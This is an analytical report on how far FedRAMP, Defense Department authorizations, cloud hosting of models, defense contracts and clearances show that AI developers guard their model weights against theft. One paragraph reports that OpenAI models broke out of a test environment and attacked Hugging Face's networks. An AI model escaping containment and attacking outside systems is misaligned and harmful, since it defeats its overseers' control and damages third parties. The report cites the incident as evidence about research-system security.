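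Training clusters are the most debatable case. OpenAI promises not to train on its FedRAMP customers' data, so its clusters shouldn't handle any. But an attacker who tampered with training could plant a hidden behavior in a model that agencies later use. An assessor could insist on examining the cluster, arguing that it is like the servers that build ordinary software, which can also introduce a flaw into the finished product. A provider could reply that such an attack is improbable, or that its tests would catch the flaw before release. The rule depends on the word "likely", and FedRAMP's definition, "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", doesn't settle the argument.

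The provider's narrower reading will probably prevail in most cases. FedRAMP wrote the rule partly to spare companies from reviews of components that don't affect the service's security, and it leaves the provider to determine and document the boundary. Schellman describes the change as "handing scoping authority" to the provider. It adds that FedRAMP doesn't want companies to spend time hardening services that don't touch federal data and couldn't affect it.

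There is even less reason to include research machines in the assessment's scope if researchers use separate accounts and networks. The main exception is a system that the whole company shares, such as a single login system, because any fixes the assessor requires there also benefit the research network.

Unreleased weights normally stay outside the scope of a FedRAMP authorization until the developer loads them onto servers that agencies use. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026, and made them available to federal customers a day later under its existing certification, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). It had shown them to selected partners in late June and must have trained them before that. A thief who wants a model before the public has it would prefer to copy it during those earlier months, when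 it may never have been on a machine that a FedRAMP assessor examined.

A new model doesn't necessarily require another assessment. Under the 2026 rules, a provider that judges that a change adds no substantial new security risk can make the change first and notify agencies within ten business days. Only changes that the provider judges "transformative" require 30 business days' notice.

Following the same logic as the scope rule, a provider must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An intruder who stole weights from a server answering agencies' requests could probably also have read some prompts, so the provider should report the theft. If the intruder took unreleased weights from an isolated research cluster, FedRAMP's rules would not require the developer to tell anyone.

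In 2026, OpenAI models, including one from the GPT-5.6 series, broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded that he did not want companies with that approach to information security "in the federal marketplace". Months later, OpenAI's entry still showed its service as certified. This is consistent with the rules, because a test environment without agency data was probably outside the boundary of the service that FedRAMP certified. The incident is therefore better evidence than the certification of how carefully OpenAI runs its research systems.

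### Indicators that bear on weight theft

Where the certification applies, several of the indicators would make model weights harder to steal. FedRAMP wrote the indicators for cloud services in general, so how much they protect weights depends on how the developer applies them.

| Indicator | How it could hinder a thief | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Fewer people and programs can read the weights | The provider decides who needs to |
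| Just-in-time authorization | A stolen administrator's login has powerful access only for short periods | An insider can request access for a plausible reason |
| Restricted network traffic | Limits on outbound connections can block or slow the copying of a very large file | No fixed cap on how much data may leave |
| Central, tamper-resistant logs | Intruders find it harder to hide what they did | Investigators may read the logs after the weights have gone |
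| Response to suspicious activity | The provider disables a privileged account that behaves oddly | Someone has to notice first |
| Automated management of keys and secrets | A stolen key stops working sooner | A thief may need it only once |
| Supply-chain risk | The provider looks for weaknesses in outside software and services | An unknown flaw in a trusted product |

Outbound traffic deserves the most attention because stealing model weights means moving an enormous file past the monitoring, which is harder to hide than a password that fits in a single message. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked the network indicator to further SP 800-53 controls, including one on preventing exfiltration (the removal of data from a network) and another on detecting covert exfiltration. These are the right controls for the problem, but FedRAMP lists them as related controls and doesn't specify how much data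 may leave or how quickly a provider must notice. A developer that capped outbound traffic from its weight servers at a very low rate could present evidence for the indicator, but so could one that reviewed its firewall settings every month.

An agency can see the difference because providers must record how they approach each indicator, but the public mostly sees the class. OpenAI, for example, offers agencies its assessment scope and supporting evidence through its Trust Portal.

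### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

How much a certification proves also depends on what FedRAMP does when the evidence is inadequate. The fullest public account of such a case is ProPublica's report on Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

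GCC High took the older route to authorization, with the Justice Department as its sponsor. Microsoft's assessor and the department each evaluated the suite, and in early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved it. The department soon deployed it widely. FedRAMP received the documents that April and should have had little left to do, since the assessor, the department and FedRAMP were all supposed to apply the same requirements.

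FedRAMP's reviewers quickly found that important material was missing. They asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether data travels unprotected part of the way. Microsoft objected that drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail.

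Microsoft's own assessors, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, also had doubts. According to a former reviewer, both firms privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. In doing so, it effectively admitted that a paid assessor's signed report may be more favorable than its real opinion. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective action plan because it believed the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder.

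FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, a few months after the discovery that Chinese state hackers had broken into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical "deep dive" sessions, and they still did not have the diagrams. Conrad told Microsoft it would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

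Microsoft and the Justice Department fought the decision. At a meeting that December, John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him. The department had a stake in the outcome because withdrawing such a widely used system would have been expensive and technically difficult. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the review.

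When Waterman became director in the summer of 2024, he restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the suite's many services, but found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also noted that a refusal would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and judged an authorization with conditions to be a "better value". FedRAMP authorized the suite on December 26, 2024, and attached a report that described the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

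Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible, never received the second team's harsh conclusions, and has since met the conditions of the authorization. Bergin conceded that there was "always something missing" from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. Kratos stands by its assessment, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required.

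The complaint about standards has some merit, and a published standard might have shortened the dispute. But FedRAMP's reviewers gave Microsoft a template, and they say other large providers satisfied them. The second team also found problems without relying on the diagrams.

GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding. GSA, like FedRAMP, said the program makes sure that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, but does not decide whether a service is "secure enough". A 2024 White House memorandum had called for more, including an expert program able to analyze and validate providers' claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, told ProPublica that the public doesn't expect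 FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, which doesn't prove that it was insecure. But if FedRAMP would have authorized such a widely used product whether its security was good or bad, the authorization is almost no evidence of security (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The officials did find and record the problem, so an agency that read the attached report was better informed than one that looked only at the authorization status.

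It is less clear how far the lesson applies to an AI developer on the 20x route. The Justice Department had its own earlier approval to defend, but the 20x route involves no sponsor, so no agency is in that position. There is still pressure to approve AI products quickly. When GSA (2025) announced priority for AI services, it called the reviews "a critical step in getting trusted AI tools deployed across government", and an agency that has publicly committed to rapid adoption may find it awkward to turn down the best-known product. There is no public sign that FedRAMP overlooked a deficiency in OpenAI's case.

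### Who reads the evidence

FedRAMP has little capacity for another review like that of GCC High. After cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, it has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica. Meanwhile, it has been authorizing services much faster. By July 2025 it had authorized 114 in fiscal 2025, compared with 49 in all of fiscal 2024, FedScoop reported. In November 2026, FedRAMP counted 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x.

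If two dozen people each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but review applications, they would have 43,200 hours, enough for about 90 reviews of 480 hours each. In practice, they also write rules, run pilots and oversee existing services, which leaves less time for reviews. Most services are much simpler than GCC High, and machine-readable evidence should save time, so a faster review isn't necessarily careless. Still, people who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA responds that the program has stronger oversight than it did in 2020.

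If FedRAMP doesn't decide whether a service is secure enough, the agencies have to, and their record is uneven. Around the start of the GCC High review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor. ProPublica notes that FedRAMP had authorized many of the resulting packages despite missing details. ExecutiveGov reported that in an earlier GAO survey, 15 of 24 agencies had not fully implemented FedRAMP and its key procedures.

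The latest audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), examined how four agencies handled monitoring, incident response and service agreements after approval, using two cloud systems at each agency. The agencies had fully carried out all three practices for only three of the eight systems, and had fully performed continuous monitoring for only those three. Most had written a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the security information that providers sent them.

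GAO acknowledges that the eight systems it reviewed are too few to represent the whole government, and the audit did not test whether the providers themselves were secure. But an agency would learn through monitoring that a provider's controls had deteriorated since its assessment. When officials don't read the monitoring reports, a provider can stay certified on outdated evidence.

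## AI models hosted in government clouds

OpenAI took its own service through FedRAMP, but a developer can also reach federal agencies by placing its model on a platform that already has approval. Anthropic did this in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership*, although it had also shown interest in getting its own authorization. The platform's owner runs the model on its approved servers, and agencies send their prompts there. The developer can advertise that its model is available at a high government security level, even if no government assessor has examined the developer's own network.

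Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP and the Defense Department certify cloud services, whereas AI models "are software components, not cloud services". Neither program authorizes Claude itself, and agencies stay compliant through the platform that hosts it. "Claude at FedRAMP High" therefore means that Claude runs on a platform authorized at that level.

### Whose approval it is

The Defense Department uses its own scale, the Impact Levels (IL), to rate cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL2 is for unclassified data that needs no special controls, IL4 and IL5 are for controlled unclassified information, and IL6 is for Secret data. IL7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants a cloud service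 a provisional authorization, which lets each part of the department authorize its own use of the service, according to *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*, written for Microsoft by wesand (2024). Like FedRAMP, the levels concern the government's data, not the developer's model weights.

Through Amazon Bedrock, AWS offers models from many developers, including in GovCloud, its isolated regions for sensitive government work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models on Bedrock gained FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval in GovCloud in May 2025. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* reported that Amazon received the authorizations. Anthropic and Meta supplied the models.

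AWS authorizes each model separately, but it operates the service for all of them, so a model's authorization doesn't necessarily show that anyone has vetted its developer. Customers who build applications on the service benefit similarly. AWS says their applications inherit the compliance of the service and its models, so customers don't have to start their compliance paperwork from scratch.

Google's Vertex AI hosts Claude at FedRAMP High but only at IL2, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI*, while Anthropic's models reach IL5 on Amazon's cloud. The difference comes from the hosts, since Anthropic's security for its own systems is the same in both cases.

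OpenAI's models entered government clouds through Microsoft. In August 2024 Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running them, was approved as a service within the existing FedRAMP High authorization for Microsoft's government cloud, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024). Approvals at IL4 and IL5 followed in September. By April 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported approvals for Secret and Top Secret work as well, which meant it offered OpenAI's models at every level of government classification. FedRAMP did not certify OpenAI's own service until January 2026, so the earlier approvals, including the one for Top Secret work, are evidence of Microsoft's security rather than OpenAI's.

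### Claude for Government and FedStart

Anthropic describes Claude for Government as its own "FedRAMP-High authorized product", but the authorization belongs to Palantir, a data-analytics company that does much of its business with defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir's FedStart program lets other software companies put their products inside its approved environment. Palantir (2023) advertised that FedStart met every control for FedRAMP and IL5, including encryption, vulnerability scanning and incident response. The program's AWS marketplace listing promises companies that they can avoid "an onerous and expensive accreditation process".

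Palantir announced in April 2025 that Anthropic was joining its federal cloud service. Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that the product runs in a dedicated environment within Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. The FedRAMP Marketplace therefore lists it under Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* entry dates that certification to November 19, 2024, about five months before Anthropic joined. An assessor may have examined the Claude application when Palantir added it, but only as one more product inside Palantir's boundary.

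The announcement also shows that treating plans as results can mislead. Palantir and Anthropic said that FedStart would make the Claude application available at IL5, but in late 2026 Anthropic said on its website that Claude for Government was not an IL5 environment and directed customers who needed one to Bedrock.

Neither Claude Enterprise nor the API that Anthropic runs itself has a FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic is seeking one for Claude Enterprise at the Moderate level through the 20x route, but has given no date. If granted, it should be stronger evidence of Anthropic's security than the High status that comes through Palantir, because an assessor will have examined a service that Anthropic operates.

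### Secret and above

Hosting works the same way on classified networks. Palantir obtained a provisional authorization at IL6 in October 2022. Two years later, it began offering Claude to defense and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). It hosted the models in its IL6 environment through AWS. Anthropic also offers Claude through Bedrock in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions. According to DefenseScoop, Microsoft put GPT-4 into an air-gapped Top Secret cloud (one physically cut off from outside networks) in 2024 so that the Defense Department could test it.

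On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to bring AI onto its IL6 and IL7 networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. An agreement is weaker evidence of security than an authorization. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing details, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all of them had full authorization.

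Some deployments followed. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that users of Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had been working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal for unclassified work, at the end of August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department's press releases indicated all three had cleared IL5.

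Michael also said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Claude. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department rejected the terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. The dispute was about what the military may do with Claude, not how well Anthropic guards its weights, so the loss of these deployments is little evidence that the weights are easy to steal.

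### The open-weights test

Readers can check whether a hosting approval is evidence that a developer keeps its weights secret by looking for approved models whose weights are public.

In June 2026, AWS announced FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval for three families of models on Bedrock in GovCloud. The announcement, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), treats all three alike. The first family is OpenAI's closed models, whose weights OpenAI does not release. AWS says GPT-5.4 is the one available in GovCloud. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes GPT OSS as "open-weight". Anyone can download its weights or Nemotron's, so stealing them from GovCloud would give a spy only what is already free.

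The May 2025 approvals also covered both Claude, whose weights are secret, and Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. The longer list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* includes Claude, ten versions of Llama, and the small Mistral 7B, whose weights are also public.

These open models received the approval, so it doesn't depend on keeping weights secret. Models with public weights evidently pass as readily as models with secret ones, so approval is almost no evidence that a developer keeps its weights secret (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The assessors' job is to protect agencies' data, which gives them the same reason to restrict access to a GPT OSS server as to a GPT-5.4 server.

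AWS has strong commercial reasons to host whatever its customers want, so its decision to host a developer's models is probably weak evidence that the developer guards its weights. It may still prefer to work with well-run developers, which are more likely to do so. Its ordinary, non-government Bedrock service offers open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as well as from Google and OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models* (2026). A host can even run an open model without the developer's help, in which case the approval could hardly reflect the developer's security practices.

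AWS probably protects closed weights more carefully than the approval requires, since a developer would not hand over its most valuable asset without some assurances. But those assurances cover only AWS's copy of the weights, and they are in a private contract that outsiders can't read.

The test gives a similar but less conclusive result on classified networks. DW describes Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, as making "powerful open-source AI", and Michael said the department had deliberately included open-source providers. Not every company had necessarily been authorized by then, so this shows only that the department was willing to run open models on Secret networks, and therefore that it did not require companies to keep their weights secret as a condition of entry.

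### Where the copies are

Copies of a popular model are stored in many places. The table lists where copies of a Claude model might be and which credentials apply to each place. Anthropic doesn't publish where it stores its models, so the first three rows are inferences from how developers normally work. The other rows are based on Anthropic's account of where it offers Claude.

| Where a copy may sit | Who runs the service | Relevant credential |
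|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Anthropic | None announced |
| Research storage | Anthropic | None announced, though SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits may cover some company-wide controls |
| Commercial serving: Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's API | Anthropic | SOC 2 and ISO 27001; FedRAMP Moderate pending for Claude Enterprise |
| Partner cloud: Bedrock in ordinary US regions | AWS | FedRAMP Moderate |
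| Government cloud: Bedrock in GovCloud | AWS | FedRAMP High, IL4/5 |
| Government cloud: Vertex AI with extra government controls | Google | FedRAMP High, IL2 |
| Government cloud: Claude for Government | Palantir | FedRAMP High |
| Classified enclave: AWS Secret region | AWS | IL6 |

The number of copies could be smaller or larger than the number of rows. Claude for Government may not need its own copy, because Palantir said in 2025 that the application could run the model through Bedrock and Vertex AI. The classified enclave may hold Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, instead of the commercial version. Palantir says it has also extended its IL5 and IL6 approvals to customers' own premises and to equipment in the field, on the principle of "authorize once, use many". Any model a customer ran there would be another copy to guard.

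The credentials get more demanding further down the table, and the models get older. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) publicized the company's first GovCloud approvals, which covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models might follow. AWS's approval for OpenAI's models came two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, when GovCloud customers had GPT-5.4. The delay is sometimes short. Claude for Government typically gets new models shortly after their commercial release, but by then they have already spent months in the places at the top of the table.

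A thief needs only one copy, and the weakest will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sits in five places: a training cluster, research storage, commercial servers, a partner cloud and a government enclave. Over a year, an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the copy in research storage and a 1% chance of stealing each of the other four. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing at least one copy is

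**1 − (0.90 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 13.5%**

Making the government enclave perfectly secure would reduce the overall risk to about 12.7%. Halving the risk in research storage, from 10% to 5%, would reduce it to about 8.7%. An attacker with a limited budget would probably concentrate on research storage, in which case improving the enclave would help even less.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to count government hosting in a developer's favor, because the enclave holds an additional copy of the model. That copy leaves the risk unchanged if the enclave is perfectly secure and raises it slightly otherwise.

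### What isolated hosting does protect

The hosts protect the model copies they hold. AWS keeps GovCloud physically and logically separate from its other regions, and only US citizens on US soil operate it. AWS encrypts data in storage and in transit, and its servers use a security chip to prove that nobody has altered the platform. AWS also says that no operator, from either AWS or the developer, can access the model weights while the model is answering requests.

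AWS keeps each developer's Bedrock models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Theft through a recruited insider is one of the hardest kinds to defend against, but a foreign intelligence service that recruited an Anthropic engineer could not use the engineer's ordinary access to take the weights from Bedrock. The engineer might still be able to take them from Anthropic's own storage.

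These are AWS's descriptions of its own product, and the promise about operators applies "during inference", when the model is running. The weights also have to be sent from the developer to AWS and stored, and their safety in storage depends on who controls the encryption keys. The government approval may not be the reason for these protections. AWS presents the ban on operator access as part of the design of Mantle, the engine that runs models on Bedrock generally, so business customers may benefit from it as much as agencies do.

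An air gap is stronger, because a machine with no outside connection cannot send a stolen file out. An attacker has to get a person or a device into the building, or recruit someone who already works there. The host's approval is therefore decent evidence that a copy in an air-gapped Top Secret cloud would be very difficult to steal remotely. This would matter a lot if the model existed only there, but an earlier copy must have existed elsewhere unless the developer also trained the model inside the enclave.

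Government hosting could also improve a developer's security indirectly. To sell Claude for Government, Anthropic had to produce what agencies' security officials ask for. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* mentions tamper-evident audit logs and documentation to support agencies' own authorizations. Customers can also request a description of Anthropic's security architecture and a summary of its penetration tests. Engineers who have built tamper-evident logs for one product know how to build them for research storage, and classified work brings in cleared staff who are used to stricter rules.

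A developer probably learns more from certification when it does more of the work itself. A company that seeks its own FedRAMP certification has to find and fix its own weak controls. FedStart's customers pay Palantir largely to avoid that work, and a developer that only hands its weights to AWS may have to change even less.

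## Defense contracts and staff with security clearances

When agencies use a model through a cloud host, the government may never examine the developer. A defense contract could be better evidence of the developer's own security, because officials choose the developer and sign an agreement with it. How much better depends on what the Defense Department checks before signing and what it requires afterwards.

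### The 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, for uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to office work. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier.

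All four awards appear to be prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* says the department uses these agreements to fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations for traditional contracts. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists such agreements with Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. The notice doesn't name xAI, but xAI probably signed through AIQ Phase, since that company received identical terms on the day CDAO announced xAI's award. The June notice for OpenAI, reproduced in HigherGov's contracts database entry *HQ08832590012*, describes the same type of agreement. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* calls the deals indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency orders work as needed, but the official notices are more authoritative.

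A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement, not a sum it has promised. At signing, the department committed $1,999,998 to each company, or 1% of the ceiling, for a total of just under $8 million across awards worth "up to $800 million".

Large Pentagon technology contracts often spread their headline sums over many years, but OpenAI's $200 million award was due to finish in about one (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the end of March 2026, however, HigherGov listed only about $2.0 million as committed. An amendment had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar. The Pentagon may have spent more through other agreements, but the $200 million figure is a poor guide to how much it had bought from OpenAI, and so to how much reason it had to inspect the company.

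In its announcement, CDAO praised the companies' technology and talent and presented the awards as proof that the department can buy "at the speed of emerging technology". The announcement contains nothing about a security review. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the models before making the awards. A defense official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks "as part of" the prototyping, which means after signing, and declined to elaborate.

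Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the reply "a missed opportunity" to explain how the department would test the models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing takes much more time than the department spent on these contracts. Both were mainly concerned with whether the models would behave reliably, and a model can pass every test of reliability even if its weights are stored on a poorly defended server.

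In response to questions from DefenseScoop, an Anthropic official cited the company's "rigorous safety testing" and its ISO 42001 certificate for managing AI systems. The certificate is not evidence of military testing. The official also said that Anthropic does not share its model weights. If so, the award did not give the government a copy to protect, although the cloud companies that run Claude for agencies still need copies.

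The agreements might contain strict security terms. After a lawsuit, the Defense Department gave The Intercept, a news organization, more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes provisions for exchanging information, training military staff, running simulated crises and forecasting the risks of future models. It reports no terms on how the companies must guard their weights. In a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement, the government redacted an entire section called "System Oversight". The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section.

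Even the readable text may not be final. OpenAI and the department said that two of the released documents were drafts. The Intercept (2026) responded that it had requested only final contracts and that none of the documents was marked as a draft. An outsider can't assume that the agreements have strong security terms, or that they have none.

### Four identical ceilings

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the June award's $200 million ceiling "reflects the Department's trust in OpenAI" to bring AI into critical work responsibly. A month later the department gave the same ceiling to three competitors. If the ceiling measures trust, the department trusted all four companies equally. The awards therefore can't help a reader decide which of the four is most secure.

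The awards distinguish the four recipients from other developers mainly by capability and nationality. CDAO described the recipients as leading US companies and said the awards brought in the best US-based talent. A French developer with excellent security was unlikely to be chosen, and so was an American one that didn't want military work.

xAI's award drew the most criticism. A week before the announcement, an update to xAI's chatbot, Grok, had led it to make racist remarks and call itself "MechaHitler", as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025), a senator called the contract "dangerous" and demanded an explanation of how it had happened.

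*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when the department had been considering other companies for months. In September, Warren asked whether Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive and until recently a government adviser, had received improper consideration, and who would be accountable for any security failures. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* records AIQ Phase's award as the result of full and open competition. Both accounts can be true, because a late entrant can win an open competition, but officials have less time to examine a company that enters late.

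The department told Mathews that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies to broaden its experience with frontier AI. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that a spokesperson, asked about Warren's letter, said only that the department answers members of Congress directly. xAI did not comment to either publication. The department may have had good answers, but it did not publicly describe any security check that xAI had passed.

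In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok on classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote again in March, citing reports that a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA) had found "particular security concerns" with Grok that other models did not have. Her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) adds that the General Services Administration had reportedly raised concerns too.

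Warren is a longtime critic of Musk, and the letter relied on press reports. It raises concerns about offensive output and leaked conversations, not stolen weights. But if the reports are accurate, the department accepted a supplier despite an unfavorable finding by some of the government's best security experts. As with FedRAMP's review of GCC High, an approval is hardly any evidence of security if officials grant it regardless of what the reviewers find.

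### Rules that can follow defense work

Some defense contracts impose fixed security requirements, most importantly through DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. The clause requires a contractor that handles controlled but unclassified defense information to protect its own systems according to a NIST standard, SP 800-171, and to report cyber incidents affecting that information within 72 hours. If the contractor stores the information with an outside cloud company, the service must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate.

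SP 800-171 is a shorter standard based on SP 800-53, the catalogue behind FedRAMP. NIST wrote it to help companies and universities keep sensitive government information confidential on their own machines. Model weights also need to be kept confidential, so most of the standard's requirements, such as limiting access, keeping logs and controlling removable storage, would be useful on a research cluster. But the standard applies only to systems that hold or protect the government's controlled information, which doesn't normally include a developer's own weights. A custom model trained on controlled military data might be an exception.

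For years, defense contractors mostly judged their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check their compliance, and began adding it to contracts in November 2025.

| CMMC level | What the company must meet | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The company itself, every year |
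| 2 | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The company itself or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Level 2 plus 24 enhanced requirements aimed at advanced attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

Level 3 would be unusually good evidence, because government employees do the assessing and the extra requirements are meant to stop state-backed hackers. But it would cover only the systems that handle the department's information. A developer could put its defense work on a small, separate network, have that network certified, and leave the rest of the company unchanged. Many defense contractors do this because it is much cheaper than bringing a whole company up to the standard.

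Neither the clause nor CMMC automatically applies to the 2025 awards, because both belong to the rules for procurement contracts, and a prototype other transaction agreement is a different legal instrument. Officials can negotiate similar protections into such an agreement, and a careful official would, but an agreement's existence isn't evidence that they did. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement. An ordinary production contract would usually include the clause, but the department can also use an other transaction agreement for production.

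Anthropic has gone some way toward the standard anyway. In 2026 it obtained a third-party attestation against Revision 3 of SP 800-171, and on that basis it tells customers they can use Claude Enterprise for controlled unclassified information, even though the product has no FedRAMP authorization. The attestation is better evidence of ordinary enterprise security than the $200 million award, because an outside party compared the company's controls with requirements that Anthropic did not write.

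Anthropic releases the attestation letter only under a non-disclosure agreement, so the public can't check who the assessor was or what it examined. The letter supports the use of a commercial product and is hard to read as a finding about training clusters. It also isn't a CMMC certificate, since CMMC relies on the older Revision 2 and has its own assessors. A defense contractor putting controlled information into Claude Enterprise would still need to check whether the letter satisfies the clause's separate test for cloud services.

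### What a clearance covers

Developers also point to employees with security clearances. A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. An agency or a cleared employer must sponsor the applicant, who must need access for their job and normally be a US citizen.

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some aspects of mental health. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, especially for Top Secret access, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether anything in the findings could make the person disloyal, careless or easy to blackmail. Once cleared, an employee may see only the classified information that the job requires.

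The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment, so an arrest or a sudden large debt can prompt a review long before the next investigation would have been due. Most private employers run a background check only at hiring.

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can work on classified contracts. The government examines who owns and controls the company, with particular attention to foreign investors, and clears its senior managers. The company must appoint a security officer and run a program to detect insider threats. The company does not have to store classified material itself, because its staff may do all their classified work at government sites.

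Clearance vetting addresses theft by people with legitimate access, which SOC 2 and FedRAMP assessments handle poorly. A Google engineer, for example, copied confidential AI files, and a foreign intelligence service looking for a recruit will be interested in people with debts or hidden foreign ties. Vetting is far from perfect, since Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. But an AI developer would be harder to recruit from if everyone who administered its model weights had been vetted this way than if it relied on a hiring check.

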